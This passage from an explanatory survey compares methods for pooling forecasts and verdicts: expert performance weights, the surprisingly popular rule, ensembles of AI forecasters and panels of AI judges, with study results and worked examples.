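Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 53 of the 58 studies that Cooke lists, but they were scored on the same questions used to set them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 studies. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the pool on the rest, and repeated this for every possible division of the questions. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

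Performance weights had the higher combined score because they produced narrower distributions. Their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for a perfectly accurate assessor. Their advantage in combined score was also larger in studies where the best expert got all the weight. On a panel with two camps, giving one expert all the weight means choosing one camp, so an organiser who worries more about missing the truth than about a wide distribution has less reason to use performance weights.

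Some experts are consistently more accurate than others, so the weights don't merely reward luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting differences in skill. By luck alone, the real panel's average accuracy score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was above it in 20.

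It is harder to tell which experts deserve more weight. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, researchers recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were left out. If the leading experts belong to different camps, the choice of a few test questions could move the pooled forecast from one camp's view to the other's.

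Weighing the camps this way also depends on whether the calibration questions resemble the real one. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions about the same subject whose answers will become known soon after the interviews, and regard past results from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. They also see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and cite two studies that found a negative relationship between experts' skill at giving percentiles and their skill at judging how quantities are connected. For the drug panel, past approval decisions would be a closer match than the number of months earlier reviews took, which might be a poor guide to who is better at predicting approval.

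Language models may also have seen the answers in training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from a prediction market. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% more accurate than the small ones, but the gap was only 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Pooled forecasts that used weights fitted to the older questions still beat every single model and every simple average on the newer ones. An organiser should nevertheless test models on recent questions when possible, or she may reward memory instead of forecasting skill.

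### Short records and distant questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* notes that a true test on the quantities experts are hired to estimate is rarely possible, because those quantities often remain unknown for years. The 42 wins out of 49 show that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others, which is weaker evidence about a question that will take decades to resolve.

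Bayesian updating shows when a short record is informative. Suppose two camps put the chance that a dam will fail within a century at 2% and 90%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The chance of ten years without a failure is then 99.8% according to the low camp and 79% according to the high camp. If the camps start with equal weight, ten such years lower the high camp's weight only from 50% to 44%. If the high camp instead expects trouble only after the concrete has aged for fifty years, it predicts a first decade without failure as confidently as the low camp does, and the weights hardly change.

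A record of short-run forecasts can't show which camp is right if both expect the same near future, however many years the record covers. The organiser needs to find something the camps disagree about now, such as how fast cracks will grow, and that disagreement must also be the reason their long-run forecasts differ. If the high camp is right about cracks but its forecast of failure depends on earthquakes, its success with cracks is at most weak evidence of general skill.

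### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs neither later events nor a track record. Each member answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The organiser then chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that received more votes than the members predicted on average.

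One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that others will get it wrong, so they expect many yes votes, and the people who say yes expect even more. The actual share of yes votes is lower than either group predicted, which makes "no" the method's answer.

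Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model, everyone knows what share of people would vote yes if the correct answer were yes and what share would if it were no, but nobody knows which answer is correct. Those shares are 95% and 67% for Philadelphia, and 67% and 17% for Columbia.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
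|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in yes | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must treat the two questions alike. The linear pool, for example, gives yes a probability of 50% on both. The predictions distinguish the two questions, and the surprisingly popular answer is correct on both.

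To use the method on the drug panel, the organiser would ask each member how many of the ten will call approval more likely than not. Suppose the low camp knows about a halted trial that few others have heard of, and expects seven. The high camp expects nine. The average prediction is eight, but only five members call approval more likely than not, so the organiser would choose "no approval". The method gives her an answer but no probability, and on a panel this small, one member's vote changes the share who call approval likely by ten percentage points.

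### What the method needs, and how it has done

The method has been proven to select the best answer given the available evidence, but the proof assumes a very large panel of honest people with a common prior. Without a common prior, a fringe belief can win simply because its supporters know they are unusual. Suppose 95% of people reject a conspiracy theory and expect 99% to reject it, while the 5% who believe it expect 90% to reject it. The average prediction is that 98.6% will reject it, but only 95% do, so the conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular. This is a serious problem when camps disagree because their priors differ.

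Members can also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying members for honest answers and accurate predictions. For questions about the future, they recommend asking which outcome is more likely given current evidence, since nobody can know the outcome yet.

Tests of the method covered 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The method can help even when nobody has a decisive fact, as with the artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional took into account that expensive works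 are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once per person. The method corrected for this repetition by requiring only about a quarter of the votes to settle on a high price.

Results with language models have been much less encouraging. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved that when models do at least as well as guessing and err independently, majority voting gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. In a simulation of four models with accuracies from 60% to 90% on two-choice questions, majority voting was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 80%. The models had no shared bias for the surprisingly popular rule to correct, so its adjustment only lowered accuracy. Ai and colleagues reached 90%, about the accuracy of the best single model, by using the predictions that each model would have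 implied if it had given a different answer.

Real models do share biases, but the surprisingly popular rule still hasn't worked well on them. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 answers per question from five open-weight models and found no consistent improvement from any of five voting rules, including this one. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was correct 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at answering correctly. The rule needs an informed minority that expects to be outvoted, and these models seldom included one. The sample is small, and stronger models might behave differently.

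In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and its relatives were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but their confidence estimates had 21% to 32% less calibration error. The predictions may therefore be more useful for deciding how confident to be than for choosing an answer.

Small panels are a further obstacle. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used only three models, too few for the usual comparison of votes with predictions. It instead averaged the models' predictions of one another's marks and treated the results as exploratory.

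### When one camp consists of near-copies

| Method | What the organiser needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Evidence to which the camps gave different probabilities | New weights for the camps |
| Classical model | About ten similar questions with known answers | A weight for each member |
| Surprisingly popular rule | A large panel whose members can predict one another's votes | An answer without a probability |

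None of these methods detects copying by itself. Suppose eight of ten forecasters are copies of one model that says 2%, and two independent forecasters say 90%. If the organiser gives each camp a weight of 50%, the copies make no difference to Bayesian updating, and the good trial result again raises the pooled forecast to 77%. If she weights each member equally, the low camp starts with 80% of the weight, and the same result raises the pooled forecast only to 49%. Further evidence can overcome the low camp's extra weight, since the copies affect only the starting weights.

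In the classical model, the eight copies all receive the same score, so an independent expert needs eight times that score to have as much influence as the group. Luck on the calibration questions is also a bigger problem, because it affects all the copies in the same way, whereas it would partly cancel out across eight independent experts. More calibration questions would reduce the effect of luck but not the copies' combined weight.

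Copies of a member can reverse the surprisingly popular answer. Suppose six of nine people say that Philadelphia is the capital and three say it isn't. With the predictions in the table above, "no" wins. Adding ten copies of one yes voter raises the yes share to 84%, just above the new average prediction of 83%, so "yes" wins. The copies add votes but no knowledge, and the other members didn't account for them in their predictions.

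Near-copies are a particular concern with language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Ai and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17% of these questions, and the best of their methods, which estimates each model's accuracy from how its answers relate to the others', was right on 25%. That method would be vulnerable to a camp of near-copies, because they agree with one another whether or not they are right.

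The organiser can avoid most of these problems by counting each group of near-copies as one member, as she would with forecasters who relied on one source. To find the groups, she needs a record of the members' past mistakes, so a track record helps even with the two methods that don't formally require one.

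## Ensembles of AI forecasters

An AI forecasting system usually pools several forecasts for each question. It may run one model many times, run several models once each, or do both. Repeated runs of one model have the same training and much the same blind spots, so pooling them mostly removes noise. Pooling forecasts from different models can also offset their mistakes, provided the models make different ones.

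### Ten runs and a supervisor

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each question to ten agents. Each agent is a language model that searches the news using queries it chooses, then reports a probability with its reasons. The table shows how different ways of combining the ten forecasts scored on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting real events.

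| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean (linear pool) | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor also searches for new evidence | 0.1125 |
| Mean, extremised by 1.73 | 0.1076 |
| Geometric pool, extremised by 1.73 | 0.1085 |

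The mean, trimmed mean and median perform almost equally well, and all three improve on a single run. The three rules give the same forecast when runs split evenly between two values, so their similar performance is not evidence about how to pool even splits. With an uneven split of six runs at 2% and four at 90%, however, the mean is 37%, the trimmed mean 35% and the median 2%.

A supervisor is another language model that reads the ten forecasts and their reasons. Without new evidence, supervisors did worse than the mean, and Alur and colleagues found that they gave outlying opinions too much weight. The version that worked identifies the points on which the agents disagree and searches for evidence on them, for example by looking up a base rate or checking a fact that one agent asserted. It then produces a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction.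 The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

This lowered the Brier score by 0.0015, or 1.3%. Extremising the mean lowered it by about four times as much. The supervised forecast was at least as accurate as the three best individual forecasts on 34% of questions, and no more accurate than the three worst on 5%.

On the drug question, such a supervisor might find that the company had halted its trial, and replace 46% with a forecast close to 2%. If it found nothing decisive, the system would still publish 46%, and the reader would not learn that the agents had split. The two extremised pools also have similar overall scores, but their forecasts for the drug panel would be 43% and 19%.

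### Average error minus diversity

To explain why pooling helps, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. For one yes-or-no question and n forecasts with mean p̄,

(p̄ − x)² = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − x)² − (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The left side is the linear pool's error. The first term on the right is the members' average error, and the second is their *diversity*, or how widely their forecasts are spread around the mean. For the drug panel, diversity is about 0.19, which is the linear pool's improvement over copying a member picked at random.

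Diversity can't be negative, so the linear pool never scores worse than its members do on average. It beats the best member only if diversity exceeds the gap between the average score and the best score. Suppose two models have Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.14. Their average is 0.13, so diversity must exceed 0.01, which means their forecasts must typically differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Adding diversity does not always help, because it can also raise the average error. Suppose ten forecasters all give 80% to an event that then happens, so the pool's error is 0.04. If one of them had said 0% instead, diversity would have risen from zero to 0.058, but the average error would have risen from 0.04 to 0.136, and the pool's error would have almost doubled to 0.078. Douven makes the same point about language models and argues that diversity is useful when it means a weak correlation between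 members' errors, not a wide spread of forecasts.

For repeated runs of one model, the expected error of the mean is

B + V/n

where V is the variance of the runs and B is the error that would remain after endless runs. Five runs remove 80% of V and ten remove 90%. This fits another result from Alur and colleagues. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the Brier score fell sharply between one run and five, and only modestly between five and fifteen. On the ForecastBench questions, endless runs would have lowered the mean's score only from 0.1140 to about 0.1135. The searching supervisor did slightly better than that, perhaps because it found evidence that the runs had missed, although such a small difference could be chance.

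The same arithmetic limits how often the ten runs can have split. Averaging them improved on a single run by 0.0042, or by 0.0059 using the single-run score of 0.1199 from the comparison of supervisors. A typical run was therefore only six to eight percentage points from the mean. Even if all the disagreement had come from questions with five runs at 2% and five at 90%, only 2% or 3% of questions would have split that way. We can't tell from the overall scores which rule is best for a split panel, because they reflect almost entirely questions on which the runs roughly agreed.

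### Choosing which models to combine

Aitchison and colleagues asked how to divide five forecasts per question among AI models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They scored the linear pool of each of the 101 possible five-forecast teams with at most three forecasts from any one model.

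The best ensemble combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the best ensemble without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower. Excluding the trained model lowered the best score by about 0.6 points, and excluding either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. Gemini and GPT-5 gave such similar forecasts that one could largely replace the other.

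Because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, its advantage is probably smaller on new questions. They also used the same pooling rule throughout, so the experiment shows which models to combine but not how to pool their forecasts.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compared pooling rules on ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models and configurations. It sorted them into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 questions in common, and tried to match the best forecaster in each group by pooling two weaker ones. The 1,121 pairs included those in the case study where linear pooling did so well.

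| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best forecaster | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 28% | 96% |
| Log odds, learned weights | 7% | 91% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6% | 66% |
| Log odds, equal weights | 5% | 61% |

With equal weights, it made little difference whether probabilities or log odds were averaged. Both rules did better with weights learned on a random half of each group's questions and scored on the other half, and linear pooling improved much more. But the learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so this rule isn't quite the usual linear pool. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for example, turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%, which corrects forecasters who expect too many events to happen. In a control experiment, correcting each forecaster individually could not, in general, explain the gains.

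Teams larger than two added little. With the learned linear rule, at least one pair matched the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. The count was 12 for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five. These counts favour pooling, because an organiser would have to identify the successful team before knowing the outcomes.

In Douven's study, fifteen models answered without searching the web. On the 94 questions that resolved after all their training data ended, pooling the ten cloud models' forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.312 with the mean, 0.343 with the median and 0.360 with the geometric pool. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all three. The mean probably scored best of the three because it stayed closer to 50%, since the mean of all fifteen models was no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones. Douven suggests instead that the mean captured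 more signal than the median.

Logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from older questions, scored 0.241. It gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the pooled forecast. The size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were, but hardly to its accuracy.

Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts, Gemini Pro's minus Claude Haiku's. It gives 50% whenever the two agree and always stays between 27% and 73%. The formula scored 0.243, but this result is hard to interpret because it is barely better than always forecasting 50%, and the search for the formula used about half of the 94 questions.

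Models from different companies often make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is too strong, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome makes errors correlate even when forecasters have separate evidence. The two calibrated forecasters with independent clues that were each right 80% of the time have an error correlation of 0.64. The models' errors are more alike than that, but 0.77 alone doesn't show that a second model adds nothing.

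### When the best model beats the ensemble

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a tournament in which most ensembles did worse than the best model. Twenty language models predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, while the projects were still raising money. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and the projects' wins determined its ranking. The score was the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by money raised, with 1 for a perfect match.

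| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| The three best models | About 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best human expert | 0.67 |

Ensembles of all twenty models, of open-weight models and of humans also did worse than Gemini alone. Several ways of combining the rankings gave similar results.

The decomposition helps explain this. A weak member raises the average error, and if it makes many of the same mistakes as the others, it adds too little diversity to compensate. The best human expert scored only 0.45, so pooling her ranking with Gemini's mostly diluted Gemini's. However, the decomposition applies to squared errors and guarantees nothing about rank correlations. The three best models each scored between 0.71 and 0.74, so their ensemble did slightly worse than every member, which can't happen when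 a linear pool is scored with the Brier score.

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the single best model is better than simple averaging or voting for this task. But it is hard to know in advance which model that is. In a second tournament with 26 projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, behind a version of GPT-5 at 0.69, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 in the first tournament to 0.49. The case for using one model is strong only when a long record shows that it is clearly ahead.

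The second tournament also tested repeated runs. Adding up ten runs raised the scores of three models by between 0.02 and 0.07, but lowered that of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.46 to 0.30. The average change was about zero. Csaszar and colleagues attribute this to the runs' shared training and similar interpretations of the prompt. Repetition did help Alur and colleagues' agents, perhaps because each searched separately and could find different evidence.

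### What a split means for runs and for models

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) matches pooling rules to the ways reports can arise. Its simulations confirm that averaging probabilities suits reports that describe alternative cases when only one case applies, multiplying odds suits independent evidence from a starting point of 50%, and averaging log odds suits reports that repeat the same evidence. For reports of 30% and 80%, these rules give 55%, 63% and 57%. All three are above 50%, so a test that counts only correct yes-or-no answers gives them the same score.

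Suppose the drug panel consists of ten runs of one model, five at 2% and five at 90%. Some runs may have missed an important article, relied on the wrong base rate or read the question differently. More runs would show more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but they wouldn't make either answer more likely to be correct. The multiplicative pool's 0.02% would therefore be a serious mistake unless each run had found separate evidence.

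The organiser should read the runs' reasons to find out which of these happened, and share any missing evidence, as she would on a human panel. If the runs interpreted the question in two ways and she doesn't know which interpretation will apply, it makes sense to average their forecasts, weighting each interpretation by the probability that it will apply. The number of runs that chose an interpretation is a poor substitute for that probability.

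Suppose every run of one model gives 2% and every run of another gives 90%. More runs won't help, because each model's runs already agree. The split may come from the models' training, or from a consistent difference in how they search for or weigh evidence. The organiser can treat the models as rival hypotheses and weight them by their records on similar questions.

She should average each model's runs before pooling the models, as Aitchison and colleagues do, so that the result doesn't depend on how many times she ran each one.

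### Letting models deliberate first

Models can also read one another's forecasts before anyone pools them. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 Metaculus questions with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In groups of three, each member made its own forecast, then saw all three forecasts with their reasons and could revise its own. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups had one copy of each model, and others had three copies of the same model. Group members received either the same background information or different parts of it.

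The table gives the average log loss, a logarithmic score on which lower is better and a constant 50% earns 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Deliberation improved the scores of the mixed groups by 4% to 5%, while the copies did slightly worse. Only the result in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for four tests. The mixed groups were already ahead before deliberation, by at least as much as they then gained from it. Choosing different models may therefore matter more than having them deliberate.

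Schneider and Schramm expected deliberation to help most when each model held different information, but the gains were about the same. The extra information hadn't made the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, so there may have been little worth sharing. So we can't tell from this experiment whether deliberation would help a panel whose camps have different and important evidence. The searching supervisor's results suggest it is more useful to look for new evidence on the disputed points than to reread the old arguments.

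These scores, too, are averages over all questions. In a group of three that splits two against one, the median always comes from the majority, so persuading the third member may hardly change the pooled forecast, but it does remove the visible sign of disagreement. An organiser who lets models deliberate should keep their first forecasts, or she won't be able to tell whether the panel agreed from the start or its minority gave way.

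### Pooled bots and pooled professionals

Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better.

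In spring 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, professional forecasters led by 1.25 points, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on different questions, comparing AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

In the summer round, the two teams were level, but four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. Choosing which bots to include mattered far more than adding more of them. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and Wilson found that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

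## Panels of AI judges and their use in oversight

A forecaster eventually learns whether the event happened, but many questions that developers put to language models have no later outcome to check, such as whether an essay deserves a pass or whether a chatbot's reply is safe. An AI judge is a model that answers such questions. It receives the output to assess, usually with marking criteria and sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference between two outputs, or a flag for content that breaks a rule. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, note that developers also use these verdicts to train other models, so a judge's mistakes can spread.

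Developers combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. They can take a majority vote, average the judges' scores or probabilities, or require unanimity. A unanimity rule lets a single judge flag an output if every judge must approve it, or prevent a flag if every judge must support it. When judges vote on several connected criteria, the majority verdicts can contradict one another, as the votes on the drug's approval did.

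### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average error of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of judges is n when r is 0 and one when r is 1. For any r above 0, it never exceeds 1/r, however many judges the developer adds.

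Hossain and colleagues measured r, the correlation between judges' errors, for ten AI judges, which they made by giving five open-weight models two different prompts each. The judges had to choose the better response in 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with trusted answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

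More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so averaging their verdicts reduces random variation only as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges would. This figure, called the effective number of judges, doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. The three models' majority verdict was right on 93.3% of pairs, while a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models, with an effective number of 3.8, was right on 91.5% of the same pairs.

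The formula also assumes that every judge has the same weight. If a panel consists of two independent camps, each containing five copies of one judge, the average correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is 2, which is correct. With eight copies of one judge and two other independent judges, the effective number is only 1.5, although counting the copies once would give three. In Hossain and colleagues' data, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors would have corrected about a third of the majority's mistakes on RewardBench, but the organiser needs questions with known answers to identify which cluster to remove.

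### Voting rules on nine judges

Better voting rules may not help much when judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on four sets of 1,000 items. In the first two sets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for some observations. 100 people had already answered each item in these three sets, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The fourth set came from RewardBench.

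On the first set, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Across all four sets, they were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5. By comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on the first set to 0.46.

The table shows how often each method gave the correct answer. The last row is for simulated judges with the same individual error rates at each level of difficulty, but independent errors.

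| Method | Sentences, first set | Sentences, second set | Explanations | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without an answer key. Neither this method nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. The best single judge beat every voting rule on three of the four sets, but a developer would need an answer key to identify that judge.

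Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they might seem. On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

### A split over three exam answers

Some disputes have no answer key that everyone would accept. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 language models marked the same 15 essays from a mock bar exam. All of them were given the question, the official marking rule, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

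The examiners mostly agreed on 12 of the 15 essays. The other three all answered one question about company law. Each candidate reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith.

| Essay | Strict examiner | Second examiner | Third examiner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
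| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Under the marking rule, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rule doesn't specify which category applies when the decisive section is missing. On the first essay, the strict examiner considered the omission fatal, while the other two gave credit because the candidate had argued from good faith without naming the section. The three marks average 5.3, which falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, a category none of the examiners chose. A six-mark difference could easily decide a three-question exam with a pass mark of 15 out of 30.

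The two lenient examiners gave the three disputed essays scores of 6 to 8. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 had average scores for these essays in or near that range, with 16 inside it, four slightly below and two slightly above. Three more had averages between those of the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner, though it gave one of the essays 5.5.

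The AI judges can therefore look more reliable than the examiners. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across all 15 essays, it was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners, so nearly all of the difference comes from one gap in the marking rule.

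The AI majority doesn't settle which examiner is right. The three leading models all mentioned the missing section when they explained their marks, so the dispute is about how the rule should treat the omission, and the rule allows both readings. The 22 judges' opinions are also unlikely to be independent, given how strongly AI judges' errors correlate elsewhere. Legal skill doesn't seem to explain their choice. Eight of the models had also taken the exam. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but both sided with the lenient examiners.

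Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing AI judges reinforces the majority view. If two of the three humans on a panel are lenient, a developer who picks the AI judge that agrees best with the panel will tend to reject a strict one. The study is small, with three disputed essays on one question and three examiners, so the strict reading could be common or rare among Thai examiners.

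### What verdicts and pooled labels leave out

Sometimes one judge flags a problem and the majority outvotes it. In Xu (2026), *Cherry-pick Override*, three AI judges assessed claims using evidence that human fact-checkers had collected. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. Of 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labeled as conflicting, the panel wrongly took a side on 28. All three judges took the same side on 14 of the 27 that had complete votes. On the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side.

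One of the 150 claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel rejected the claim with an average confidence of 96%. Confidence was generally little help in identifying mistakes, averaging 90% when the panel wrongly took a side and 93% when it was right to take the side it did.

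Xu recovered some of the lost information by asking newer judges whether the evidence pointed both ways, without asking for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had earlier taken a side on some claims with conflicting evidence, and they now answered yes for about two-thirds of those claims.

Separate questions can also show why judges prefer different outputs. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. (This figure excludes two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses.) On one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave consistent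 answers found the first more insightful. The judges agreed on how the plans differed but not on which quality mattered more, which is the reverse of spurious unanimity.

Many other splits concern facts. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 92% of the time on which was more harmful. If judges split because their priorities differ, the developer can set those priorities directly. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' opinions on each attribute but learned new weights from labelled examples, which raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66% to 72%.

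Pooling human ratings can make AI judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from six people of how well 400 notes by programmers explained why a program was changed. On the half of the notes that divided the raters most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

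Selecting items on which raters disagree also lowers the human score. Using summaries of computer code, He and colleagues put a human rater in the AI judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human appeared to outperform those two by an even larger margin than GPT-4-turbo did. High agreement with pooled labels on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that an AI judge can replace human reviewers.

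### When to call for a review

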